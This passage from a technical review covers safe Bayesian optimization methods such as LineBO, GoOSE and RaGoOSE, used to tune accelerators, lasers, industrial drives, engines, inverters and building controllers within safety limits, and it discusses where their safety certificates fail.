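Other parts of the model were more conservative. The prior standard deviation was as large as the entire range from zero loss to the loss limit, so every setting counted as unsafe until nearby data showed otherwise. If the highest loss reading at the seed is half its limit and there is no measurement noise, the first certificate extends from the seed by about 6 percent of the allowed range, or about 3 percent with β = 2. The first steps are therefore shorter than the step limit allows, and the step limit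 matters only once the safe set has grown.

Kirschner and colleagues plotted the model live along each line so operators could see the predicted safe interval and correct a lengthscale that looked too long. If a trial is worse than predicted, there may be no certified setting within the step limit. In that case, they recommend returning to an earlier safe setting and restarting with a shorter lengthscale.

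### Forty parameters at SwissFEL

The first accelerator tests took place at SwissFEL and used the original method, without a step limit. Kirschner, Nonnenmacher and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Optimisation for Fast and Safe Parameter Tuning of SwissFEL*, tuned up to 40 parameters at once: 24 target values for the beam's horizontal and vertical position in the undulators, 5 quadrupoles in front of them, and the gaps of 11 undulators. A gas detector measured the pulse energy. The program averaged ten measurements per trial, ran one or two trials per second, and paused if the beam signal disappeared.

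The search converged in about 30 minutes and fewer than 2,000 trials. With all 40 parameters, it reached good pulse energies after 800 trials, or about 15 minutes. In another comparison, the researchers detuned the machine and ran LineBO and Nelder-Mead twice each from the same starting point. Nelder-Mead is a classic search method that moves a small cluster of trial points away from the worst one, and accelerator physicists often use it as a benchmark. LineBO was faster and reached a higher pulse energy, but the researchers had too little machine time for more runs.

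The safety constraint in these tests was a minimum pulse energy rather than a limit on losses because, according to the original LineBO paper, the loss monitoring system was unavailable for technical reasons. A minimum pulse energy is still useful because it could let operators tune the laser while other scientists are running experiments with it. Falling below the minimum would spoil some of their data but would not damage the machine.

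With 24 parameters, the safe version of LineBO stayed above the minimum, while the version without the constraint repeatedly fell below it. The safe version also performed better because it spent no trials on settings with very low pulse energy. Safety constraints usually slow the search, and the advantage here probably depends on how much of the search space is useless. The evidence for safety comes from this comparison. The 40-parameter result is a single run, and its published plot marks only the initial and final pulse energies, not a safety limit.

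### The interlocks at HIPA

The HIPA experiments were a stricter test because they included limits that could stop the machine. Kirschner and colleagues tuned quadrupoles in the beamline between the pre-accelerator and the first of two cyclotrons. A better-shaped beam at this stage causes fewer losses farther on. The team minimized a weighted sum of about 60 loss-related readings from around the machine.

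There were 224 safety constraints, one for each signal that could interrupt the beam. Most of these signals were current or temperature readings from collimators (blocks that trim the beam) or readings from loss monitors. Where a signal had a warning level below its interlock level, the researchers used the warning level as the limit. A method could therefore violate such a constraint without stopping the beam, which gave the safe methods a second margin in addition to τ.

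The first tests used a beam current of 100 microamperes, about a twentieth of the production current. Losses are generally lower at low intensity, which leaves more room below the limits. The researchers moved five quadrupoles away from their normal settings so that there was something to improve. At full intensity, about 1,930 microamperes, they tuned all 16 quadrupoles in the beamline but started from the normal settings, because detuning them could have been dangerous.

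| Method | Low intensity, 5 magnets | Full intensity, 16 magnets |
|---|---|---|
| Nelder-Mead | Violations in trials 2–4, interlock in trial 12 | Not reported |
| A-LineBO without the safety check | Interlock in trial 19 | Not reported |
| CMA-ES | Violation in trial 12, no interlock | Interlock, stopped after 50 trials |
| Safe C-LineBO | No interlock | Interlock, stopped after 110 trials |
| Safe A-LineBO | No interlock | No interlock in two runs |

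CMA-ES is an evolutionary method that samples a cloud of settings and adjusts the cloud's size and shape based on the results. It has no safety constraints, and the PSI researchers kept its steps very small. At low intensity it reached about the same final loss as the safe methods, but its steps grew larger near the optimum. The researchers explain that the loss barely changed there in some directions, so the method spread its samples more widely to detect a difference in loss.

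At low intensity, A-LineBO without the safety check stopped the beam after 19 trials. The safe version, which uses the same kind of model and chooses directions in the same way, did not stop the beam, even without a step limit. This suggests that the certificate prevented an interlock, but each method was run only once, so the difference could be due to luck. With the step limit, safe A-LineBO converged fastest of all the methods.

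The step limit also saved time, because the feedback systems needed longer to settle after large changes. Safe C-LineBO without the limit took about 1.5 times as long as safe A-LineBO with it. Computing the bounds for all 224 constraints added about 1.5 seconds to each trial, compared with a hundredth of a second for the version without constraints.

#### Why a safe method stopped the beam

At full intensity, safe C-LineBO with the step limit (C-LineBO-loc) triggered an interlock after 110 trials, while A-LineBO-loc completed two runs without triggering one. Unlike the low-intensity runs, both used an earlier configuration that had no safety margin (τ = 0) and combined all 224 constraints into one by taking the highest normalized loss reading at each setting.

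Combining the constraints is logically correct, since every reading is below its limit if the highest one is. It also makes the computation much faster. But the highest reading is harder for a GP to predict than the individual ones. Suppose that monitor A stays at 70 percent of its limit while monitor B rises steadily across five neighbouring settings:

| Setting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
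| Monitor A | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Monitor B | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 110% |
| Highest reading | 70% | 70% | 70% | 90% | 110% |

After trials at the first three settings, the data used to model monitor B separately show a clear rise. The data used to model the highest reading are flat, and the sharp bend in that function at the third setting violates the model's smoothness assumption.

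Kirschner and colleagues give two possible causes for the interlock. The combined constraint may have been less smooth than the model assumed (misspecification), which would make the confidence bounds false, or a monitor may have been so close to its limit that noise alone pushed the reading over. They could not tell which, partly because the protection system stops the beam before the program can record the reading. As a result, the GP also gets no measurements from the trials that would be most informative about the limit.

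Their remedy is to make the parameters more cautious, with a larger safety margin and shorter lengthscales. The low-intensity experiment used such a configuration, but they report no full-intensity run with it, so nobody has shown that it would have prevented this interlock. With only one interlock in three runs, the risk in future runs is also very uncertain. If each run had the same independent chance of an interlock, a 95 percent confidence interval for that chance would extend from about 1 to 91 percent.

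### A second SwissFEL run without losses

The same paper describes another SwissFEL experiment, in which the researchers combined 16 loss monitors into a single constraint. They compared CMA-ES with safe A-LineBO, with and without the step limit. The number of tuned parameters is unclear. The text mentions 10 target values for the beam position, but a figure caption mentions 24, the same number as in the 2019 experiments.

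All three methods reached a similar final pulse energy. Without the step limit, A-LineBO often caused sharp drops in pulse energy during the search, while the version with the limit kept it high and steady. The loss monitors recorded no losses during these runs, so the experiment supports using the step limit but did not test the safety certificate.

Snuverink notes that PSI's software was tricky to install, used a lot of memory in long runs, and still needed an operator. Before each trial, the software checked that the beam was on and the feedback systems were stable. In December 2021, the researchers also used it to tune 20 devices on a beamline for muons (short-lived particles similar to heavy electrons), this time without any safety constraints. A-LineBO steadily increased the muon rate, while adjusting one device at a time made slow progress.

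### Laser synchronization for the European XFEL

The European XFEL, a free-electron laser near Hamburg, has a different tuning problem. Scientists there start a chemical reaction with one laser pulse and observe it with an X-ray pulse, so they need to know the time between the two pulses to within femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second). A chain of lasers and optical fibres distributes a timing signal over 3.4 kilometres. Temperature, humidity and vibration disturb the signal, and a PI controller at each laser and fibre link corrects the errors. Each controller has two gains, one for the present error and one for the accumulated error.

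*A Safe Bayesian Optimization Algorithm for Tuning the Optical Synchronization System* (Lübsen, Schütte and colleagues, 2023) combined LineBO with a modified version of SafeOpt called MoSaOpt. On each line, the algorithm first explores by testing the edge of the safe set, where a trial is likely to certify the most new settings. When the uncertainty at the edge is small enough, it freezes the safe set and looks for the best setting inside it.

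Once the safe set is frozen, the algorithm can refit the kernel without the danger that led Berkenkamp and colleagues to keep theirs fixed. The lengthscales are deliberately short during exploration. Fitting them to the data afterwards usually makes the model smoother and the search faster. If the new lengthscales are too long, the search may choose a poor setting, but it cannot certify any new settings as safe on that line.

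The performance measure was timing jitter, the root-mean-square timing error at the end of the chain, and the safety constraint was an upper limit on that jitter. A similar setup led to the quadrotor crash, where tracking error kept falling until the vehicle lost control. In the model of the synchronization system, however, jitter grows without bound as the controllers approach instability. A limit on jitter therefore also prevents instability, provided the algorithm detects the increase early enough.

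The test on the full chain was a simulation of five subsystems with ten gains and almost no measurement noise. Each method ran from ten different starting points. LineBO found the optimum after 296 trials with MoSaOpt and after 671 with SafeOpt. Searching two-dimensional planes instead of lines gave slightly better settings but took 1,365 trials with MoSaOpt and 2,284 with SafeOpt.

The hardware test used a much smaller laboratory system at DESY in Hamburg, with one fibre link and one laser to tune. A second laser supplied the reference signal. Lübsen and colleagues compared LineBO and MoSaOpt with Nelder-Mead, again from ten starting points. With one second of measurement per trial, LineBO reached a good setting in about 80 seconds, while Nelder-Mead sometimes failed because of the noise. With ten seconds per trial, Nelder-Mead found equally good settings but needed about 400 seconds.

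These results show that the method is fast and tolerates noise on real equipment. They provide less evidence about safety, because the published comparison covers jitter and speed but not how often a trial crossed the limit. In workshop slides a year later, Lübsen and colleagues (2024) warn that the guarantees are valid only "if the true hyperparameters are known".

### Newer accelerator methods without a certified safe set

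Bayesian optimization is now common at accelerators. In an overview talk, Edelen (2025) lists successes such as optimizing pulse energy at LCLS, an X-ray laser in California, and loss rate at SPEAR3, an electron storage ring. Certified safe sets seem to be much rarer. The review *Bayesian Optimization Algorithms for Accelerator Physics* (2023) describes constrained methods as more or less safe depending on how likely they are to violate a limit. Several recent projects have tried to make violations unlikely without using SafeOpt or LineBO.

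Kuklev, Eldred and colleagues tuned the Fermilab Booster, a 50-year-old proton accelerator in which a single bad pulse can exceed the trip limits. In *Optimization of the Fermilab Booster Using a Hybrid Bayesian and RL Framework*, they report that standard Bayesian optimization caused several large violations of their efficiency constraints. They considered SafeOpt but judged that it performed too poorly with many settings to use on the running machine. LineBO addresses this problem with many settings, but they do not compare their method with it.

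They instead changed the score that determines the next trial. Their "risk-aware" terms penalize settings that are far from earlier trials, have uncertain predictions, or have too high a predicted risk. They also started with a model that predicts bad results for unexplored settings. With these terms, they tuned 24 quadrupole settings without a beam abort while raising the beam intensity from 50 to 100 percent of its normal level. A later run with 48 settings improved transmission efficiency by 0.4 percent or percentage points (the paper is unclear), a useful gain on a machine that already loses few particles.

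This is a good practical result, with more settings than in the HIPA experiments. The method shares many elements with certified methods, including a GP, confidence in its predictions and a cautious prior, but no theorem limits the probability of a violation. This difference may matter less in practice than in theory, since the HIPA experiments did not meet their theorem's conditions either.

Other teams mainly limit how far and how fast the settings can move. SuperKEKB in Japan collides electrons with positrons, and large changes in its injection settings can cause beam aborts. In *Implementation and Deployment of an Injection Tuning Tool Using Bayesian Optimization*, Kato and Mitsuka (2025) tuned three settings with a relatively low risk of equipment damage. Their program searches a small region around the current settings for 40 trials, moves the region to the best setting it found, and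 repeats this one to three times. It also divides every change into steps of at most 0.0015 millimetres or milliradians. Experienced operators chose the size of the regions, so the safety of a trial depends on their knowledge that sudden losses do not occur nearby. In tests in late 2024, the tool improved injection efficiency by up to 32 percent.

A physics model can also reduce the number of settings to test on the machine. At TRIUMF in Vancouver, Hassan, Shelbaya and colleagues used a digital twin to set the focusing and used Bayesian optimization only for the steering (*Operational Accelerator Tuning via Model-Coupled Optics and Bayesian Steering*, 2026). Limits on each device and its rate of change applied throughout, and interlocks guarded against losses. In three experiments, this method reached high transmission in a sixth to a quarter of the trials that a fully Bayesian search needed.

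At the Los Alamos Neutron Science Center in New Mexico, the accelerator drifts during the search itself. In *Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization and Extremum Seeking for Drift-Tube Linac Tuning at LANSCE*, Leon, Rivera Orona and colleagues (2026) tuned the strength and timing of the fields in four accelerating modules, eight settings in all. Their GP combines a model trained on 2,000 simulated settings with a correction learned from the machine. In the version with a hard step limit, no setting could change by more than 0.2 percent or 0.2 degrees per trial. After the Bayesian search, the program switches to extremum seeking, which makes small, continual changes to the settings and follows the ones that improve the beam. It needs no model, so it can track a moving optimum.

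On the real accelerator, the combination reduced losses at the end of the machine by about 25 percent. Leon and colleagues considered adding an explicit minimum for the number of surviving particles, but found in simulation that the step limits already kept the number high. If losses change gradually, a step limit restricts how much worse one trial can be than the last. Unlike a certificate, it does not stop a series of small steps from crossing a safety limit. *Experimental Safe Extremum Seeking* (2023) describes a modified version of extremum seeking that treats beam loss as a safety constraint and measures it through the beam current.

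## Goal-directed safe tuning of industrial drives, engines and power converters

The electric drives that position parts in factory machines have far fewer settings than an accelerator. A typical controller has three or four gains, so a search can cover them all together instead of moving along one line at a time. But the best gains change with the load, and a drive that needs regular retuning cannot run nearly 2,000 trials, as the search at SwissFEL did. Researchers in Zurich have therefore applied GoOSE (Goal-Oriented Safe Exploration) to several such drives. It needs fewer trials because it explores only where doing so could lead to better settings.

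### How GoOSE chooses a trial

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, designed GoOSE as an add-on to any ordinary optimizer. The optimizer proposes settings, and GoOSE decides whether the machine may run them. Besides the usual safe set, GoOSE keeps an optimistic safe set. This contains every setting that further trials might still certify if the safety readings turn out as good as their upper bounds allow. A round has four steps:

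1. The optimizer proposes the most promising setting in the optimistic safe set.
2. If the proposal is already in the safe set, the machine runs it.
3. If not, GoOSE ranks the uncertified settings by priority, for example by how close they are to the proposal. It finds the highest-ranked ones that a single trial inside the safe set could certify. Among the safe settings that could do this, the machine runs the most uncertain.
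4. GoOSE updates the GP and repeats step 3 until the proposal is certified or drops out of the optimistic safe set. In the first case the machine runs it, and in the second the optimizer makes a new proposal.

The loop eventually ends because GoOSE stops testing a safe setting once the gap between its bounds is smaller than a chosen accuracy ε.

GoOSE saves experiments by testing the edge of the safe set nearer the proposed setting, as the worked example from the first section shows. With β = 2, a seed with a margin of 1 certifies 0.47 lengthscales on either side. If the optimizer proposes a setting 0.9 lengthscales to the right, GoOSE tests the right-hand edge. If the margin there is again 1, the safe set extends to 1.08 lengthscales and includes the proposal. SafeOpt might test the left-hand edge first, since both edges are equally uncertain. The edge gets much larger when there are more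 settings to tune. With 20 levels per side, a square safe region has 76 of its 400 grid points on the edge, while a cube has 2,168 of its 8,000.

Turchetta and colleagues compared GoOSE with SafeOpt and with StageOpt, which finishes exploring the safe set before it starts to optimize. On random functions of one and two settings, GoOSE converged fastest, by a wider margin with two. In the worst case, it needs as many trials as exploring the full safe set, because the optimizer may keep proposing settings in every direction.

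*Transductive Active Learning* (2024) points out that GoOSE expands the safe set by the same rule as SafeOpt. The two methods therefore differ only in which trials they choose, and GoOSE does not make an individual trial safer. In their experiments, Turchetta and colleagues replaced the multiplier from their safety theorem with a constant β of 3 and dropped the Lipschitz constant, as Berkenkamp and colleagues also did. Fiedler and colleagues warn that practical implementations of SafeOpt-type methods typically rely on heuristics that invalidate the safety guarantees.

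### A rotary drive with changing friction

*Safe and Efficient Model-free Adaptive Control via Bayesian Optimization* (König, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) applied GoOSE to a real rotary drive of a type common in semiconductor and solar manufacturing. The drive has a permanent-magnet synchronous motor, and three nested control loops regulate its position, speed and motor current. The researchers left the current loop unchanged and tuned the position gain, the speed gain and the time constant of the speed controller.

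The performance measure was the average position error during a movement. One safety constraint limited the highest peak in the torque's frequency spectrum within a fixed band, and a second limited the largest position error. Like angular velocity on the quadrotor, the torque spectrum reveals vibration while some margin remains.

The original GoOSE was too slow for a running machine and needed a Lipschitz constant that nobody knew. König and colleagues replaced this constant with an estimate of the constraint's slope from the GP. A bad estimate can misdirect exploration but cannot cause an unsafe setting to be certified, because certification still depends only on the confidence bound. They also used a particle swarm to search the optimistic safe set without computing all of it, and added a task parameter for the current operating conditions, which works like the flight speed in the quadrotor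 experiments.

#### Simulated comparisons and drift

The only comparison with another optimizer was a simulation against constrained Bayesian optimization, which requires no safety certificate. In ten runs of each method, constrained Bayesian optimization reached the best gains after a median of 18 trials, compared with 35.5 for GoOSE. It broke a limit in 27.8 percent of those trials, while GoOSE never did. Both methods found equally good gains, so in this case the safety requirement roughly doubled the number of trials needed.

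The test of gradual wear was also a simulation. The damping in the drive model rose steadily by 30 percent over 300 trials, and the algorithm used time as its task parameter. The kernel discounted old readings only slightly, so a reading from 300 trials earlier still had a correlation of 0.985 with the present. But with β = 3, this still reduces the certified margin at a setting by about half a prior standard deviation. GoOSE broke no limits in any of the ten repetitions.

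König and colleagues then removed the task parameter to see whether it mattered. In one simulation they doubled the drive's moment of inertia and later restored it. The heavier drive vibrated less, so aggressive gains produced good readings and entered the safe set. When the inertia returned to normal, these gains were no longer safe, but the model still contained the readings from the heavier drive, and the algorithm broke both limits several times.

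#### Trials on the real drive

On hardware, the researchers first changed a feedforward gain, which adds a correction based on the planned movement rather than on an error. They ran 50 trials at each of five values. The search did not converge within the first 50 trials, but at the last value it needed only 16 because it could reuse the earlier data. In the second experiment, they increased the friction by wrapping elastic bands around the axis and fixing them to the frame. The algorithm estimated the friction from the average torque. Its performance returned to near normal after about 10 trials, and it adapted almost immediately when they removed the bands.

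Neither experiment broke a limit. But the 250 trials with different feedforward gains are less evidence than they seem, because the drive kept running the best known gains once the search had converged. When the researchers repeated this experiment without the task parameter, some settings broke a limit, mostly the one on position error. The certificate therefore depended on a person knowing what would change and finding a way to measure it. Even with a task parameter, no valid certificate covered the first movement after the bands went on, just as none covered the first flight after a change to the quadrotor.

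The prior also made this search easier than the one on the quadrotor. The range of the position gain was only 1.5 lengthscales wide and that of the time constant 3, compared with 14 for each quadrotor gain. The printed range for the speed gain is probably a misprint, because it does not include the starting value. Lengthscales this long are safe only if the drive responds that smoothly. König and colleagues used the same lengthscales on the hardware and in a simulator they had fitted to measurements from the drive.

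### RaGoOSE and noise that varies with the setting

The usual GP assumes that repeated trials vary by the same amount at every setting. On a precise machine this is often false, because some gains give nearly identical movements while others give a good average with a lot of scatter. König, Ozols and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Risk-averse Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning*, extended GoOSE to take this into account. Their method, RaGoOSE, minimizes

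f(a) + αρ²(a),

where f is the average cost at setting a, ρ² is the variance of the noise there, and α states how much the user wants to avoid scatter. With α = 0, only the average matters.

Since the noise variance is unknown, the machine runs ten times at each setting. One Gaussian process (GP) models performance from the mean of the ten results, and another models the noise from their sample variance. The performance GP uses the upper confidence bound on the noise, so results get less weight at settings where the noise estimate is uncertain.

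This extra caution does not apply to the safety certificate, because the GP for the safety constraint still assumes constant noise. König and colleagues leave modeling varying noise in the constraint to future work. If aggressive gains make the vibration reading noisier as well as higher, the bounds could be too narrow for the most dangerous gains.

In a synthetic test with 30 repetitions, RaGoOSE broke the limit in 0.03 percent of trials, the earlier GoOSE in 0.07 percent and constrained Bayesian optimization in 7.9 percent. Requiring a safety certificate reduced violations far more than changing the noise model did.

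The hardware was a linear axis from Schneeberger, which makes positioning systems for industries such as semiconductor production. The axis has encoders that measure position to within nanometres. The researchers started from gains they had set by hand and tuned three feedback gains and an acceleration feedforward gain to minimize the average position error while the axis settled after a movement. The safety constraint limited vibration in the speed signal, and they had chosen the limit from a few earlier experiments.

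They ran RaGoOSE twice, with 100 settings each time, and compared the results with the controller's built-in auto-tuner.

| | RaGoOSE, α = 0 | RaGoOSE, α = 100 | Built-in auto-tuner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average position error (nm) | 2.46 | 2.54 | 4.99 |
| Variance of the error (nm²) | 0.0092 | 0.0083 | 0.0058 |
| Acceleration feedforward gain | 0.83 | 0.815 | 0 |

Neither run broke the vibration limit, and both halved the position error. The improvement probably has little to do with aversion to noise, because the two runs found almost equally good controllers. With α = 100, both score 3.38, against 5.57 for the auto-tuner. König and colleagues explain that the best gains on this machine happened to be in a region with little noise. The auto-tuner had the lowest variance of the three. It left the acceleration feedforward at zero, so some of RaGoOSE's advantage may come from tuning that parameter.

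The repetitions made the search slow. Each setting took 32 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds for the 2021 method, so a run of 100 settings lasted about 53 minutes instead of less than three. This may be acceptable when a factory sets up a machine, but it is too slow for one that must adapt to every new load.

### Retuning a positioning axis during operation

*Adaptive Bayesian Optimization for High-Precision Motion Systems* (König, Krishnadas and colleagues, 2024) presents the next version, which was designed for this situation. It used the same type of linear axis and the same four gains, but the payload and the length of the movement, which were the task parameters, kept changing.

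To save computing time, the researchers removed the search for expanders, the step that makes GoOSE goal-directed. Their modified method simply runs the certified setting with the lowest lower bound on cost. Two conditions on the priors are meant to keep this rule safe without letting it get stuck:

- Before any data arrive, the upper bound on vibration exceeds the limit at every setting, so nothing is certified by default.
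- Before any data arrive, the lower bound on cost is at or below the lowest cost that is physically possible, so an untested setting always looks at least as good as the best tested one.

The second condition draws the search towards poorly known settings, usually at the edge of the safe set, so the set grows without a separate exploration step. The drawback is that the priors now control exploration as well as safety, so the user has to choose them with both in mind.

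In the first hardware test, the researchers ran 135 trials, switching the payload between 0.4 and 2 kilograms every 15 trials. The modified method found good gains about as quickly as the earlier GoOSE, or slightly faster. After three payload changes, both found the best gains almost immediately. Computing time per trial stayed constant for the modified method but kept growing for the earlier one.

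This result raises some doubt about how much the goal-directed step helps on such machines. Turchetta and colleagues showed its advantage over SafeOpt on synthetic functions, but none of these three studies compared GoOSE with SafeOpt on a real drive. With four gains and long lengthscales, a simpler rule may work as well.

A second test used 300 trials with random movement lengths and a payload that changed every 33 trials. The researchers compared the final gains with those from the built-in auto-tuner and from a conventional gain table. They had built the table by recording about 1,900 combinations of gains, movement lengths and payloads, choosing the best safe gains for each recorded condition, and interpolating between them.

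The gains recommended by the modified GoOSE kept vibration below the limit for every movement length, as did the auto-tuner's. Gains from the interpolated table often pushed vibration over the limit, and at a movement length of 6 millimetres they made the axis unstable and triggered the automatic emergency stop. The table contained measurements at 5 and 10 millimetres but none in between. Interpolating between two safe settings does not guarantee a safe result, and the table, unlike a GP, provided no error bars for the interpolated values. This comparison covers the final gains, so it is weaker evidence about the safety of the 300 search trials.

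König and colleagues allowed for the possibility that the certificate could fail. After 30 new trials, their algorithm stops learning and runs the best known gains for each task, but it resumes learning if it detects a new task or a violation. It also requires seed gains that are safe for every payload and movement length. The axis returns to these gains when no other setting is certified or when the computation does not finish in time. One variant computes gains in advance for the tasks predicted to come next. The researchers note that an unexpected task could then receive gains computed for a different one, which might be unsafe.

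All these drive experiments depended on priors that the researchers chose by hand. *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2022) describes a way to learn priors from data on earlier, related tasks. In tests on benchmark functions and a high-precision motion system, the learned priors sped up convergence while maintaining safety.

### Tolerating violations on a grinding machine

Some violations during tuning are too minor to justify a slower search. *Safety-Aware Cascade Controller Tuning Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (2020) deals with a computer-controlled grinding machine with two linear and two rotational axes. The tuning focused mainly on the linear axes, which move the grinding wheel and strongly affect surface quality. Tuning uses a special mode without grinding, so a bad trial cannot spoil a workpiece, although strong vibration could still strain the machine.

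The method has no certified safe set. According to König and colleagues, it adds a logarithmic barrier to the objective it minimizes, and this barrier rises steeply as a safety reading approaches its limit. This reduces violations compared with ordinary constrained Bayesian optimization, but still allows trials whose outcomes are uncertain. The paper presents results for one linear axis and reports that the other linear axis and one of the rotational axes gave similar results.

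On the simulated rotary drive, constrained optimization needed half as many trials as GoOSE. This faster search may be the better choice if the machine is empty and its protection system can handle a few movements that violate the constraints. The same violations would be much more serious during production, or on a drive whose load changes without warning.

### Mapping an engine's fuel system

Engine developers often want an accurate model of a component before they design its controller. They need measurements across the whole permitted range, but some combinations of inputs could damage the engine. Schreiter, Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues (2015) proposed a method for this problem in *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes*. In active learning, the algorithm chooses its own measurements, here to improve a model rather than to find an optimum.

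Schreiter and colleagues' algorithm uses one GP to model the output and another to separate safe inputs from unsafe ones. Among the inputs whose predicted probability of failure is low enough, it measures the one where the output model is most uncertain. They derived an upper bound on the probability of failure. They developed the method with engines and gas turbines in mind but tested it on keeping a pendulum upright.

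Schillinger, Ortelt and colleagues, in *Safe Active Learning of a High Pressure Fuel Supply System*, carried out what they believe was the first test of this algorithm on a real system. The system was the high-pressure fuel supply of a gasoline engine, in which a pump driven by the crankshaft sends fuel to a rail that feeds the injectors. The algorithm varied the engine speed and the pump's delivery volume, and a sensor measured the pressure in the rail. The safety constraint was a maximum rail pressure p_max. The researchers expressed the margin as

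h = 1 − p / p_max,

which is zero at the limit. Since the sensor gives a useful reading everywhere in the safe region, they replaced the original safety classifier with ordinary GP regression on h. This is the same type of constraint model as in SafeOpt.

#### The path between measurements

When an engine changes speed between measurements, it passes through all the speeds in between, and rapid changes can make the pressure overshoot. A straight path between two safe operating points may also cross an unsafe region. Schillinger and colleagues therefore returned the engine to a central safe point after every measurement. Before each new measurement, the algorithm checked the destination and several points along the path to it from the centre. This check is approximate, because the pressure could still exceed its limit between two checked points.

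#### Learning the lengthscales safely

The original algorithm requires the kernel's parameters in advance, which is difficult for a new engine. One solution is to fit the parameters to initial measurements from a region that an expert considers safe and then keep the parameters fixed. Schillinger and colleagues compared this in simulation with refitting the parameters during the search. To avoid fitting too long a lengthscale to early data, they fixed the safety model's lengthscales at a quarter of the input range for the first 5 measurements. They then capped the lengthscales at that value until the 10th measurement and at half the range until the 20th.

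Each simulated run had 25 measurements, and the results are averages over ten runs.

| How the algorithm obtained its lengthscales | Measurements beyond the limit | Model error |
|---|---|---|
| From 5 initial measurements | 14.7 | 0.590 |
| From 12 initial measurements | 1.2 | 0.038 |
| From 20 initial measurements | 0.1 | 0.134 |
| Refitted during the search, with upper limits | 0.8 | 0.039 |

With only five initial measurements, almost three quarters of the remaining 20 exceeded the limit. The algorithm and safety rule were the same as in the next two rows of the table, so the difference came from poorly estimated kernel parameters. With 20 initial measurements, violations were rare, but only five measurements remained for exploring the rest of the range, and the model was less accurate.

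Berkenkamp and colleagues avoided this danger on the quadrotor by never refitting the kernel. Results from the simulated fuel system suggest that refitting can work if an engineer limits the lengthscales while there are few data. The limits are a rule of thumb, which Schillinger and colleagues motivated with a rough estimate of how often the margin should cross zero within the input range. They say this is not a formal derivation.

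#### One crossing on the test car

The hardware test used a car with a 1.4-litre four-cylinder engine. In two runs of 25 measurements each, the algorithm chose one point beyond the pressure limit. The point was close to the limit, and the researchers considered the risk to the engine small. In such cases, the measurement program was set up to look for a nearby point inside the limit and measure there instead. One crossing in 50 measurements is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.05 to 11 percent.

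After 25 measurements, the safety model correctly classified 93 percent of the safe test points and all the unsafe ones. The pressure model's error was about 13 percent higher than that of a model built from evenly spread measurements. But those measurements were chosen without regard to the pressure limit, so taking them on a real engine would be difficult without further precautions.

### A controller on a test car

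*Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) tunes a controller on an Opel Astra. Its method, MCLoSBO, checks safety with an assumed Lipschitz constant, which Berkenkamp and colleagues had dropped. The researchers tuned one controller parameter first, then used the results to choose a reasonable safe set for tuning all three. The first search improved performance by 70 percent over the initial setting, and the second improved it by about 28 percent over its own starting set. The best value in the one-parameter search was close to the edge of the safe set.

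No trial broke a safety limit, but flaws in the communication protocol corrupted several measurements, and the false values influenced the search. The researchers recovered the correct values from the car's logs only after the experiment. The safety certificate offered no protection against these faults because the usual noise assumptions do not cover them. A falsely good safety reading could lead the algorithm to certify a whole neighbourhood of unsafe settings.

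### Current and voltage control in a microgrid

A microgrid is a small electricity network that can operate on its own, for example in a remote village with solar panels and batteries. Power converters called inverters turn direct current from these sources into alternating current. When the network is isolated, an inverter also has to set the network's voltage and frequency. Its controller has an inner loop for current and an outer loop for voltage, and the best gains depend on loads that the manufacturer cannot know in advance.

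In *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Data-Driven Power Electronics Control Design in Microgrids*, Weber, Heid and colleagues (2021) used safe Bayesian optimization to tune both of the inverter's control loops. A bad setting can make the inverter unstable or cause enough overshoot to trigger a protective shutdown. On a laboratory bench this only interrupts the experiment, but in an isolated microgrid it could leave every customer without power.

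Weber and colleagues started in simulation, using software they had developed for testing microgrid controllers. It models the inverter, its filters and the connected loads on timescales of microseconds to milliseconds, including unequal loads on the three phases and components that differ from their nominal values. They used the simulator to choose the optimizer's own parameters, so that it would find good gains quickly without unsafe trials. They report that they then successfully transferred the method to a real inverter in the laboratory.

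## Safe tuning under changing conditions in buildings and process plants

A trial on a drive or a quadrotor takes seconds, but a trial in a heated room may take a day. At one trial a day, the 30 quadrotor flights would take a month, and the nearly 2,000 trials at SwissFEL would take more than five years. Conditions also change between trials, so if a controller uses less energy on Tuesday than on Monday, the cause may be the new gains or warmer weather.

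The limits also differ, because in buildings and process plants they often concern comfort, temperature or product quality. Crossing one slightly for a short time may do little harm, so it is less obvious that a search should avoid every violation.

### Weather as an input to the model

Berkenkamp and colleagues could choose the flight speed that served as their context variable. Nobody can choose the weather, so the algorithm has to measure it and work with whatever it finds. The GP takes both the setting a and the measured condition z as inputs. Before each trial, the algorithm reads the current condition z_t and certifies the settings with

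μ(a, z_t) − βσ(a, z_t) ≥ 0.

This safe set is valid only for z_t. When the weather changes, the algorithm computes a new set from the same data, and a previously certified setting may fall outside it.

In the worked example from the first section, with β = 2 and a margin of 1 at the seed, the first certificate reached 0.47 lengthscales. With a squared-exponential kernel, a change in the weather uses up part of that distance. Suppose the lengthscale for outdoor temperature is 5 °C. If the next day is 2 °C colder, only controller settings within 0.25 lengthscales of the seed are certified. If it is 2.4 °C colder, even the seed is no longer certified.

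A building therefore needs a fallback controller that is known to be acceptable in all weather, usually the existing one. As with the drives, the method can't account for conditions that nobody measures. Stenger and colleagues treat tuning with a measured context as a separate problem from tuning a system that changes over time.

### Room temperature in a simulated building

Buildings use 20 to 40 percent of a country's energy, and almost half of that goes to heating, ventilation and air conditioning. Fiducioso, Curi and colleagues (2019) cite these figures in *Safe Contextual Bayesian Optimization for Sustainable Room Temperature PID Control Tuning* as a reason to tune one of the most common controllers in this equipment. They tuned the two gains of a PI controller for room temperature, with outdoor temperature as the context. Each trial lasted a day, and they set the safety limits from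 historical data.

The search reduced the cost by 32 percent compared with the existing controller settings. However, the researchers ran every trial in a Siemens building simulator with recorded weather from Zug, Switzerland, not in a real room. They also did not report the number of violations, so the study is better evidence of possible savings than of safety.

Later work on building control has mostly used simulation. Wang, Shi and Jones (2025), in *Personalized Building Climate Control with Contextual Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, tuned a controller from occupants' yes-or-no preferences because comfort is hard to measure directly. Over two simulated months on BOPTEST, a platform for testing building controllers, utility improved by up to 23 percent. *Bayesian Optimization with Structured Measurements* (2026) describes its test as a real-world building control task, but that test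 also ran on BOPTEST.

### A budget for violations in a cooling system

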